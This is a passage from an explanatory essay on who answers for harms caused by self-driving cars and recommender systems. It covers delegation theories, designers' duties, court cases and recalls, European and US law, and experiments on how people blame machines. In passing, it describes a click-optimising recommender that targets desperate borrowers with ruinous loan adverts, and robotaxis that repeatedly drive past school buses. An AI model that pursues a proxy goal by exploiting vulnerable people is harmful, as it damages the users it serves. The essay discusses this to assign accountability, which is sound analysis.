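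Susienka has a related concern about decisions such as life sentences and refusals to pay for life-saving treatment. People facing such decisions deserve to have them made and delivered by someone who appreciates what is at stake for them. Without such a person, they would lose more than the ability to hold someone accountable for mistakes.

Semler accepts some delegation, provided the stakes are low for the people affected and the human decision-maker doesn't give up too much of her own moral life, as when an AI calendar decides whose meeting comes first. The people affected may also waive their claim to a human decision. But people who hand over too many difficult decisions may lose the skill to make them.

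The argument seems weak for emergency braking. The pedestrian's life may be at stake, but a human driver with half a second to react doesn't deliberate either, so little moral action is lost when software takes over. If the software also brakes sooner, the pedestrian has a good reason to prefer it. And if she is injured because engineers chose careless braking rules, saying that they wronged her by that choice seems to locate the wrong correctly, since the choice caused her injury.

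The argument is more persuasive for the loan. A loan officer could consider whether to offer expensive debt to someone already in trouble, and there is time to do so. A shop with no staff to review each advert could still have a person decide which groups the software may not target.

In *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, Radanliev (2026) also treats delegation as the central problem but finds it much older than computers. He defines delegated agency as goal-directed behaviour by an artificial system that humans have authorised and limited for a specific purpose. His examples include Talos, a mechanical guardian from Greek myth that had a single weak point, and the Golem of Jewish folklore, a protector that its human makers could override. For each, he asks what authority it received, how people could stop it, and where it failed. In his view, responsibility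 stays with the people who design such systems and delegate to them.

The shop's software has authority to show any loan that attracts clicks. Its managers can stop it but have no routine for noticing when they should, and it fails with the customers who are least able to bear the harm. Radanliev's principle rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't by itself settle how to divide responsibility between the shop that delegated the choice and the firm that designed the system.

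### What designers have to answer for

Whichever of these accounts is right, the people who build and deploy these machines make choices that they could have made differently. They can be asked to defend at least five kinds:

- **Goals.** Managers who tell a recommender to pursue clicks are responsible for considering how it might get them, including by finding people who click because they are desperate. The same applies to a robotaxi company that rewards short journey times.
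- **Thresholds.** Engineers should know roughly how likely a pedestrian has to be before their software brakes, and be able to justify that figure to someone crossing the road.
- **Testing.** By a standard statistical rule, a fleet that has driven n kilometres without an injury accident can claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3 in n. To show that it beats the German average of one per 1.46 million kilometres, it would need about 4.4 million kilometres without one. A large software update may make some of that evidence obsolete.
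- **Monitoring.** If Matthias is right that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, its designers have more reason to watch it after release. The shop should track defaults as well as clicks, and check whether poorer customers see worse offers.
- **Redress.** The cyclist needs someone with the authority to explain the crash, pay for her treatment and get the software changed. The man in debt needs the same, and he also needs the shop to have kept a record of which loans it showed him and why, since without one he can't even begin to make a complaint.

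## On whom do laws and courts place the duties?

The cyclist the robotaxi hit can sue the company that runs it, and perhaps the firms that supplied its sensors and software, but she can't sue the car. European and American law treats self-driving cars and recommender systems as property or products, so the duties fall on people and companies. Legislatures and courts differ over who bears them and how much a victim has to prove.

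### A traffic stop with no driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn. They stopped it and found nobody in the driver's seat. At the time, California law let officers ticket only a human driver for such an offence, so they told Waymo about the turn and let the car go.

Since 1 July 2026, an officer in California has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the car's manufacturer instead. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the company has to report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. For a single bad turn, this is milder than a ticket. But the same software drives the whole fleet, and the threat to the permit gives the company a reason to correct the fault in every car.

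### The company and the protected user

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every self-driving vehicle that the government authorises to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers for the way the vehicle drives. Regulators can sanction that company if the car breaks a traffic rule. Because the company is identified in advance, regulators don't have to work out after each crash how several firms should share the responsibility.

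The Act also protects the person in the driving seat. Its part on *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024) calls someone a "user-in-charge" if the authorised self-driving feature is on and she is in a position to take control of the car but isn't controlling it. She commits no offence arising from how the car drives. If the software runs a red light while she is reading, prosecutors can't charge her for it. They could still charge her for being drunk, because the protection doesn't cover her condition or qualifications.

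The protection can continue after she takes the wheel. Suppose the software steers toward a parked van and she takes over one second before the impact. She is still protected if the offence results from what the software did and her own driving met the standard of a careful and competent driver. That makes it harder to turn her into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

A robotaxi with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator. The law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that insurers pay for injuries under an earlier Act of 2018, and that the government can order the responsible companies to compensate people for losses or even for "annoyance". None of this helps anyone yet, because the sections protecting users did not come into force when the 2024 Act passed in May of that year. According to Carrilho's September 2026 summary, the government is aiming for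 full implementation in 2027.

Germany has allowed driverless cars in approved areas since 2021, and its Road Traffic Act divides the duties among three parties. The keeper, usually the owner or operating company, pays for injuries even if nobody was careless, up to €10 million per accident, twice the limit for an ordinary car. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the car off remotely and approve unusual manoeuvres. The manufacturer must show that the car meets the legal requirements, including protection against hacking.

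German law also requires the software to put human life above everything else. If the software can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. A car that spared Misselhorn's young doctor because of her age or profession would be illegal. A car that followed Evans and colleagues' proposal and gave extra weight to a pedestrian for being a child would probably be illegal too.

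### When a driver and a carmaker share the fault

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which a human must supervise. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

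Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and McGee, who had already settled with the victims, 67% responsible. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla alone must pay. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, jurors decided that the way Tesla designed and released Autopilot helped make inattention possible. Tesla reportedly refused a $60 million settlement before the trial.

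The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If they mean three times Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall from $243 million to about $170 million.

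The two sides still disagree about what caused the crash. The victims' side argued in September that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that no defect did, as *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported on 9 November. Tesla and McGee could both have contributed to the crash, and the jury's division of fault assumes that they did. A driver can be reckless partly because a carmaker has encouraged him to trust the car. In Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the operator, although criminal cases don't assign percentage shares of fault like the 33% in this verdict.

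### Recalls without a culprit

American regulators can also act before anyone proves fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls, in which a manufacturer must correct a safety defect in every affected vehicle. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software.

Waymo, whose cars drive with no human supervisor, has recalled cars several times. In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 cars after an empty car entered a flooded road in Texas. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo could apply an interim fix immediately because it owns the whole fleet. A month later Waymo recalled 3,871 cars that might drive into closed motorway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents, in Phoenix and the San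 Francisco area.

A recall doesn't guarantee that the fault is fixed. Waymo updated its fleet in November 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing warning lights. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

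NHTSA is also investigating a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, which would have removed about seven-eighths of its kinetic energy, and that an attentive human would have hit the child harder. Even if that is true, a careful driver might have been going more slowly past a double-parked car, and the Waymo's speed before braking was a choice its designers had made earlier. Motor1 points out that nobody can prosecute the car itself for negligence, since it isn't a legal person.

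### Is a recommendation the platform's own act?

Anyone who sues a company in the United States over its recommender system has to overcome Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. The provision clearly protects a website sued over a stranger's comment, but it is less clear whether it protects a company whose software picked out a stranger's video and showed it to a particular child.

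TikTok's software recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves, to ten-year-old Nylah Anderson. She tried it and died. A lower court dismissed her mother's suit under Section 230, but in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, revived most of it. Judge Shwartz wrote the court's opinion. As Pospis Law's *3d Circuit Permits Lawsuit Against TikTok to Proceed; Section 230 Ruled Inapplicable* sets out, the reasoning runs as follows:

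1. Section 230 covers only information that someone else provides.
2. The Supreme Court has treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts as the platform's own expression.
3. TikTok's recommendation of the video was therefore TikTok's own expression.
4. So Section 230 does not protect TikTok from a claim about the recommendation.

The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether TikTok was to blame for the death. The full court denied TikTok's request for a rehearing in October 2024, as Delehanty (2024) reports for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had supported the request.

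The argument is weak where it moves from the third step to the fourth. An editor who chooses which readers' letters to print expresses a judgment while publishing other people's words, so a recommendation could be the platform's own expression and still fall under Section 230. The Fourth Circuit took a similar view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a case about white supremacist posts that Facebook allegedly recommended to Dylann Roof before he murdered nine people in a Charleston church. Walker (2026) explains in the *North Carolina Law Review* that the court compared Facebook's ranking to traditional editorial work and held that Meta was immune. In *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*, Goldman calls the decision "flatly inconsistent" with *Anderson*.

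The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also upheld immunity in April 2026 in *Doe v. Meta*. But Judge Marsha Berzon wrote separately that she would not have extended immunity to recommending content if earlier rulings had not bound her. In *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*, Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026) take her opinion as a sign of growing pressure on the immunity. The Supreme Court declined to settle the matter in an earlier case about Islamic State videos.

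The judges disagree about whether a company is immune, but none of them treats the algorithm as a separate speaker. Whether ranking counts as expression, as with TikTok, or as editing, as with Meta, the company is the one doing it. Under any of these views, the shop in the loan case could not avoid responsibility by saying that "the algorithm" chose the advert.

### The feeds on trial

Lawyers for young users have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over the apps' design. In the first such case to reach a verdict, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley told a Los Angeles jury that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that they had worsened her depression and other problems. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, the judge told jurors to disregard the posts and videos she had seen, but they could consider features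 such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts to a feed.

In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn users. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, as CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports. The companies had argued that Kaley's family and school troubles mattered more, but her lawyers only had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor", even if it wasn't the only cause.

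The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial ended in its opening stages in November, when Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled with two teenagers who had already settled with the other companies. According to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026), the two teenagers whose cases were chosen to follow Kaley's had settled or dropped their claims, so there is still little case law on how far these duties go.

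Design is hard to separate from content. Infinite scroll would keep few people on an app if every post were dull, and a ranking system's design is largely a set of rules for choosing content. New Mexico's case against Meta ran into this problem. In March a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking consumer protection law. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered it to pay another $567 million for creating a public nuisance, a claim states have traditionally brought over blocked roads and polluted rivers. He also limited minors' hours on the apps and banned notifications at night. But he concluded that Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech prevented him from ordering changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, as KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports. Meta said it would appeal.

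Meta then agreed to one such change. In August 2026, while denying wrongdoing, it announced settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state. They require it to offer users under 18 a feed that doesn't use their personal data to choose posts. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists other terms, including a default limit of two hours a day and an independent auditor. The deal needed a court's approval. About $5 billion depends on Snap, TikTok and YouTube making similar changes, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026).

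The settlement may also delay an answer from the Supreme Court. Earlier that month, Meta had asked the Court to review rulings that let Nevada and Massachusetts sue it. In its Nevada petition, Meta (2026) argues that Section 230 and the Constitution protect its decisions about how to publish other people's posts. Both states then joined the settlement, which may leave the Court with nothing to decide.

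Some harms are easier for states to sue over than for individuals. A civil court would normally require the man in debt to show that the loan advert probably caused his own default, which he can't do. A state can sue over all the extra defaults at once. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that the judge compared the harm from Meta's apps to factory pollution. A court can act against a factory without proof that its smoke made a particular person ill.

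### European duties on platforms and software

The EU's Digital Services Act gives platforms duties that apply before anyone sues. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must explain the main factors that their recommender systems use. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also:

- offer at least one way of ranking that doesn't rely on a profile of the user
- assess and reduce the serious risks that their systems create, including risks to mental health and to children
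- pay for an independent audit every year.

A breach can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In February 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke these rules. Unlike the judge in New Mexico, the Commission can require a company to change such features if it confirms such a finding.

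The Act gives the man in debt only limited help. Under the Act, a marketplace for other sellers is an online platform, but a shop that sells only its own goods isn't. Advertisers on a platform can't use profiles based on sensitive data, such as health, to target people. That should rule out the college adverts aimed at people with post-traumatic stress, but the list of sensitive data doesn't include debt.

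The EU's new Product Liability Directive helps the cyclist more. It treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. If the company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume that the product was defective. Courts also consider a machine's ability to keep learning after its sale when they judge whether it is defective, and its maker remains liable for defects that come from updates under its control. Matthias thought it unfair to hold makers responsible for what a learning machine does later, but the directive does so, at least for compensation.

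Someone like Kaley might be able to claim under the directive, because it covers medically recognised psychological harm. She would have to blame the software's design, since the directive doesn't count information itself as a product. The man in debt couldn't claim, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

### Electronic persons

In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider several ways of compensating people injured by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make the robots themselves responsible for making good the damage they cause.

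An electronic person would resemble a limited company, which can own money, sign contracts and be sued without having a mind. It could in principle give the cyclist a single defendant when several firms had worked on the car. She could claim from the car's fund, and the firms could argue among themselves about who should refill it.

Her compensation would then depend on the size of the fund. Suppose her injuries cost $1 million and the operating company has $50 million. If the company is liable, it can pay her in full. If the company has made each car a separate person with $100,000, and the car alone is liable, she is $900,000 short. A law could require every car to carry $2 million of insurance, but it could require the same of the company without making the car a person. In 2017, Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that people could use such artificial persons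 to shield themselves from liability.

In 2018 more than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics signed an open letter against a proposal to give robots electronic personality. They thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that robots shouldn't have the legal status of a human being, with rights to dignity and citizenship, and that the company model didn't fit either, because people direct a company. The objection about human status is the weaker of these two, since a legislature can grant a right to own money without granting a right to vote. The objection about companies is more serious because, if people direct the robot, the law can hold them liable without making the robot a legal person, and if nobody does, it isn't clear who would manage the robot's money or defend it in court.

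The Commission never proposed the new status. By October 2020 the Parliament itself had concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality, and the EU has since made software makers liable instead.

### Legal persons and moral patients

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights or duties, and legislatures can create legal persons when they find it useful. If a customer breaks a contract with a company, the company is the victim in law, but its owners and staff are the people who lose money. Maritime law comes even closer to allowing suits against machines, because a creditor can bring a claim against a ship itself, and a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay him. The creditor doesn't have to find the ship's foreign owner, and nobody takes the sale to mean that the ship deserved it.

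Legal rights and duties also do not always go together. Infants can own property and inherit money years before the law holds them responsible for crimes. Since 2017 New Zealand's Whanganui River has been a legal person, with two human guardians who act on its behalf. That law reflects a belief that the river matters in itself, since the local Māori regard it as an ancestor. But the belief is much older than the statute, and passing the statute gave people who doubt that a river can be wronged no reason to change their minds.

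A dog, by contrast, is legally someone's property in most countries. Its owner can still wrong it by starving it, and laws against cruelty recognise its suffering without making it a legal person.

If a country made robotaxis electronic persons and a hacker emptied one car's compensation fund, he would legally have stolen from the car, but he would have wronged a cyclist awaiting compensation and whoever had to replace the money. If the country later abolished the status and returned the funds to the companies, injured people might have reason to object. The cars would not, unless they had some capacity, such as sentience, that gave them a claim of their own.

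## How do people judge these machines and behave toward them?

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 people in the United States to rate 26 things from 0 to 100. The list included 14 AI systems, along with humans, animals, a corporation, a river and some inanimate objects. Each participant rated 13 of the 26 after seeing a picture and a two-sentence description of each. One of the AI systems was a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software, described as supervised by a human.

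Two of the questions measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. The Tesla's average score on the two was 54.58, the highest of any AI system. A Roomba scored 23.20, a plate 9.33 and an adult human 94.28. The Tesla's score was close to a chimpanzee's and well below a corporation's. Ladak and colleagues warn that if people hold such a car morally responsible for a crash, they may pay less attention to the people who made or operate it.

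Averaging the two answers hides the difference between acting wrongly and being responsible. Someone who thought it very wrong for the car to hit a person (90) but hardly held the car responsible (20) would give it the same average as someone who answered 55 to both questions. The two answers tended to rise and fall together across all 26 things, but that doesn't show how people answered for the car in particular. Some people may also have been thinking of Tesla when they rated the car. Ladak and colleagues checked this and found it unlikely to explain the ratings, though they recommend that future studies ask about owners and developers separately.

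Participants also rated how wrong it would be to harm each entity and how much moral concern it deserves. Every AI system scored below an ant. Jennie, a robot puppy, scored highest of these systems at 35.92, while the Roomba scored 18.41 and a rock 11.74. The Tesla was among the top four AI systems, all of which have bodies. Ladak and colleagues cite two earlier surveys with similar results. In one, people placed self-driving cars at the edge of their moral concern, and in the other, they placed AI further out than apple trees and murderers.

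People can still imagine wronging a machine. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (Banks, 2021) asked 442 US residents to describe how humans might treat a social robot well or badly. Their stories included robots that suffered when someone damaged their bodies and robots that benefited when someone treated them as persons. But Banks had asked for such stories, so they don't show that people believe anyone can really wrong a robot.

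Ladak and colleagues' list included no recommender systems. If having a body raises a machine's score as something people can wrong, a recommender would probably score near the bottom. Its score for moral agency is harder to guess. Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AI systems for planning and self-control, but only the Roomba and a chess program scored lower for moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may ascribe more moral agency to machines that can do serious harm. If so, a recommender's score might depend on whether it was described as recommending household goods or loans that could ruin borrowers.

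These opinions don't settle what anyone owes a car. If most people rated fish no higher than rocks, that wouldn't change what, if anything, fish feel.

### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) had people read about invented crashes that killed a pedestrian. In their first study, with 786 US participants, each car had a main driver and a second driver who watched and could intervene. Each driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, so both were at fault.

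Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver deserved blame and how far each had caused the death. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the averages of the two ratings for cars that a human and a machine shared:

| Main driver | Second driver | What went wrong | Rating of the human | Rating of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | The machine swerved into the pedestrian | 19 | 84 |
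| Machine | Human | The human swerved into the pedestrian | 87 | 16 |
| Human | Machine | Neither avoided the pedestrian | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | Neither avoided the pedestrian | 73 | 57 |

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both did, they blamed the human more. People blamed the machine less because a human was there. In a second study, a machine that failed to swerve scored 75.6 for blame when it drove alone and 59.5 when a human was supposed to be watching it.

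The size of the difference depends on the sample and the story. In the first two studies, people rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine when both had erred. The gap was under 4 points when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. It was about 11 points when 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article, and 2.6 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read such articles. People rated the human higher every time, but the small gap in the national sample is the best guide to the American public.

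Awad and colleagues feared that juries would let carmakers off too easily when a driver had also made a mistake. A gap of 2.6 points is weak support for that. A jury can also blame a driver heavily and still punish the company, as the Florida jury did when it put most of the fault on the driver, George McGee, but ordered Tesla to pay punitive damages. That one verdict isn't a test of the theory, though, because the jury heard weeks of evidence about one crash, while the study's participants read a few paragraphs.

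People may also blame a driver who had little chance of preventing the crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) found that participants mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car, even though they recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. This attitude could turn a supervising driver into a moral crumple zone. In Awad and colleagues' second study, even a passenger in a fully automated car, who had no part in the driving, received some blame, scoring 33 when the car failed to swerve.

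### When only one of them is driving

It is less clear whether people blame a machine more than a human when each drives alone. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants each read six stories about a mistake that led to a crash. Those who read about machine drivers assigned more blame than those who read about human drivers, in both simple and complex situations. Both groups excused the driver somewhat when the situation was complex.

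*Humans, machines, and double standards?* describes a similar bias in dilemmas, where participants found human drivers' actions more permissible than those of self-driving cars. One possible reason is that people can imagine having a split second to decide and feeling torn, but find it harder to imagine a machine in that position.

Other results conflict with this pattern. In Awad and colleagues' second study, a human and a machine who each drove alone and failed to swerve received almost identical ratings, 75.7 and 75.6. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* also describes conflicting findings, including one study in which people judged a crash more harshly, and blamed the designers more, when automation had caused it. People may have no general tendency to judge machines either leniently or harshly.

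How much people blame designers seems to depend more on whether there is a human driver to blame. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites Zhai and colleagues, who found that people held humans less responsible as cars became more automated, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. It also cites Li and colleagues, whose participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible when a self-driving car caused a crash than when a human driver did. These findings suggest that the maker of a supervised car is more likely than a robotaxi company to have blame pass to someone else.

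### Robots and trolleys

Many of the older experiments asked people to judge robots in trolley problems. In 2015 Malle and colleagues compared how people judged a human and a robot who could sacrifice one person to save four. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants in that study found the sacrifice more permissible for the robot than for the human. They blamed the human much more for acting than for holding back, but blamed the robot almost as much for holding back as for acting.

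In three studies reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found that people blamed robots more for inaction and humans more for action, but only when the picture showed a mechanical-looking robot. People judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a human. The difference in blame seemed to be further evidence that people expect machines to save the greater number of lives, but it also depended on the robot's appearance. A company could therefore change how the public judges its machine by changing the casing, even if the software made the same choice.

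Later experiments have had mixed results. According to Zhang and colleagues, Komatsu and colleagues found no difference between humans and robots. Zhang and colleagues gave 195 Chinese students a trolley case with either a railway worker or an AI program at the switch. The students blamed the AI more (an average of 44 out of 100, against 32 for the worker), but whether the agent threw the switch made no difference. In another experiment, the only way to save five people was to push someone off a footbridge. The students' judgments then depended on whether the agent pushed, not on whether it was an AI.

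People's answers in these experiments vary with the robot's appearance, the kind of dilemma and perhaps the country, so they don't support a rule such as "people want machines to save the most lives". A broader pattern may be more reliable. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 randomised experiments suggesting that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If so, someone whose parked car is scraped by a robotaxi won't care much that the robotaxi was swerving to avoid a cyclist. Judging mainly by outcomes seems sensible if the software has no intentions, but it could be unfair to engineers who had good ones.

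### Credit for the machine, blame for the owner

Most of these experiments cover only harm, but *Intelligence brings responsibility* had participants judge a human driver and an AI driving assistant after a crash and after a safe outcome. When the assistant was active, participants held the driver more responsible than the assistant for a crash, by 68 points on the rating scale, but held the two about equally responsible for a safe outcome.

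Owners seem to be in a similar position to drivers. In one experiment in *The Double Standard of Ownership* (Washington and Friedman, 2025), 179 participants read that something belonging to a man named Jim had attacked an intruder in his backyard. The intruder was either a criminal or an elderly neighbour with dementia. When a robot attacked the neighbour, participants blamed Jim about one point more than the robot on a seven-point scale. When it attacked the criminal, they praised Jim 0.7 points less than the robot. They judged pet owners in much the same way.

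If this carries over to cars, an owner would take the blame when her self-driving car hits someone and get little thanks when it brakes in time. But Washington and Friedman asked only about the robot and its owner, so their results can't show how much blame people would put on a third party such as the manufacturer. Given that option, people might have blamed Jim less.

### Where the machine's share goes

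Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each read two cases in which generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, had contributed to an accidental harm, such as the deletion of a company's data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that ran it. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault in law, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the other three.

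In the first round, 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because it hadn't been directly involved. Most of those who blamed the AI didn't think such systems had minds, and the share of fault they gave it was at most weakly related to how much they thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel.

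Three jurors who started from the same position show what could happen in the second round. In a case about a leaked manuscript, each had given the victim 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. The last column assumes a loss of $100,000 and a rule that reduces the victim's compensation by her own share of the fault:

| | Victim | Company | User | Victim's compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
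| First juror | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share to the company. The second raised everyone's share roughly in proportion. The third moved so much fault to the victim and the user that the company ended up with less than before.

The number of such shifts depends on how they are defined. If the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, jurors shifted some of it to the victim or user in 71 of the 97 cases where they had blamed the AI. If it is enough to raise everyone's share in proportion, as the second juror did, the victim or user received too much in 26 of 95 cases. The second figure is safer because it doesn't assume that the company answers for everything its AI does. Some of these changes may still be ordinary inconsistency, which can't be ruled out because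 no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

The mock jurors weren't judging cars or recommender systems, and they didn't deliberate as real jurors do. But the experiment measures something that the verdict in McGee's case can't show, because that jury could divide the fault only between McGee and Tesla. Some jurors may have thought that Autopilot itself was partly to blame, and nobody knows how they divided its share between him and Tesla.

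### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People's behavior may differ from their survey answers, especially when they have something to gain. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments in which people played games for money with either another person or an AI. In one kind of game, the first player can take a small, safe payment or trust the second player with a larger sum. The second player can then share it fairly or keep most of it.

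People often hold back in such games because they expect the other player to cheat them. To separate that fear from greed, the researchers also asked participants what they expected their partner to do. Participants expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human would, but they were less willing to cooperate with it in return. They were taking advantage of the cooperation they expected rather than acting out of distrust.

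This design gives good evidence about motives because participants were randomly assigned to face a person or a machine. It gives weaker evidence about traffic, where a mistake can injure someone and the other car may have passengers. A driver who cuts off a robotaxi may also be thinking of the company, or may be acting without thought. Still, Karpus and colleagues warn that people could treat self-driving cars the same way if the cars depend on them to reciprocate.

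The tendency to exploit cooperative machines more than cooperative humans isn't universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found it among players in the United States, while players in Japan treated the two about equally. The Americans also reported less guilt about exploiting a machine than about exploiting a person, a difference that was much weaker in Japan. With only two countries compared, we can't tell whether Japanese religion, robot cartoons or some other difference explains the results.

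### Stepping out in front of a car

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to study how cautious cars would affect city streets. When a pedestrian and a driver reach a crosswalk at the same time, each wants to go first. If both go, the pedestrian is badly hurt and the driver is in trouble. If both wait, they waste time. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, and the player who seems less likely to back down usually wins.

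Pedestrians often wait for human drivers even when they have the right of way, because a driver might be drunk, distracted or aggressive. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 point by going first and loses 10,000 if she is hit. If one human driver in 1,000 fails to stop, her expected loss is 10 points, so she waits. If only one self-driving car in 100,000 fails to stop, her expected loss is 0.1 points, so she steps out. She breaks even at about one failure in 10,000.

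Pedestrians can therefore exploit the caution that protects them. Millard-Ball concludes that they could cross almost with impunity, which might make city centres more pleasant to walk in but would slow self-driving cars down and make them less attractive to buyers. Human drivers might then keep an advantage because pedestrians can't be sure these drivers will stop.

This is a model of what self-interested pedestrians would do if they knew how reliable the cars were, not an observation of what pedestrians do. Real pedestrians might misjudge that reliability, and Elaine Herzberg's death shows how dangerous it is to assume that every self-driving car will stop. People also wait out of politeness or habit, which the model's points leave out.

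At first there were few driverless cars on the road, so it was hard to observe how pedestrians behaved around them. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Ghost Driver*, solved this by hiding a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat. They recorded 67 people who met the car at a crosswalk or a traffic circle. Most managed the encounter smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. This is some evidence that people don't suddenly change their behaviour when the driver disappears. But Millard-Ball's prediction is about what people will do once they have learned that such cars always yield, and a first encounter can't test that.

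### Attacks on robotaxis

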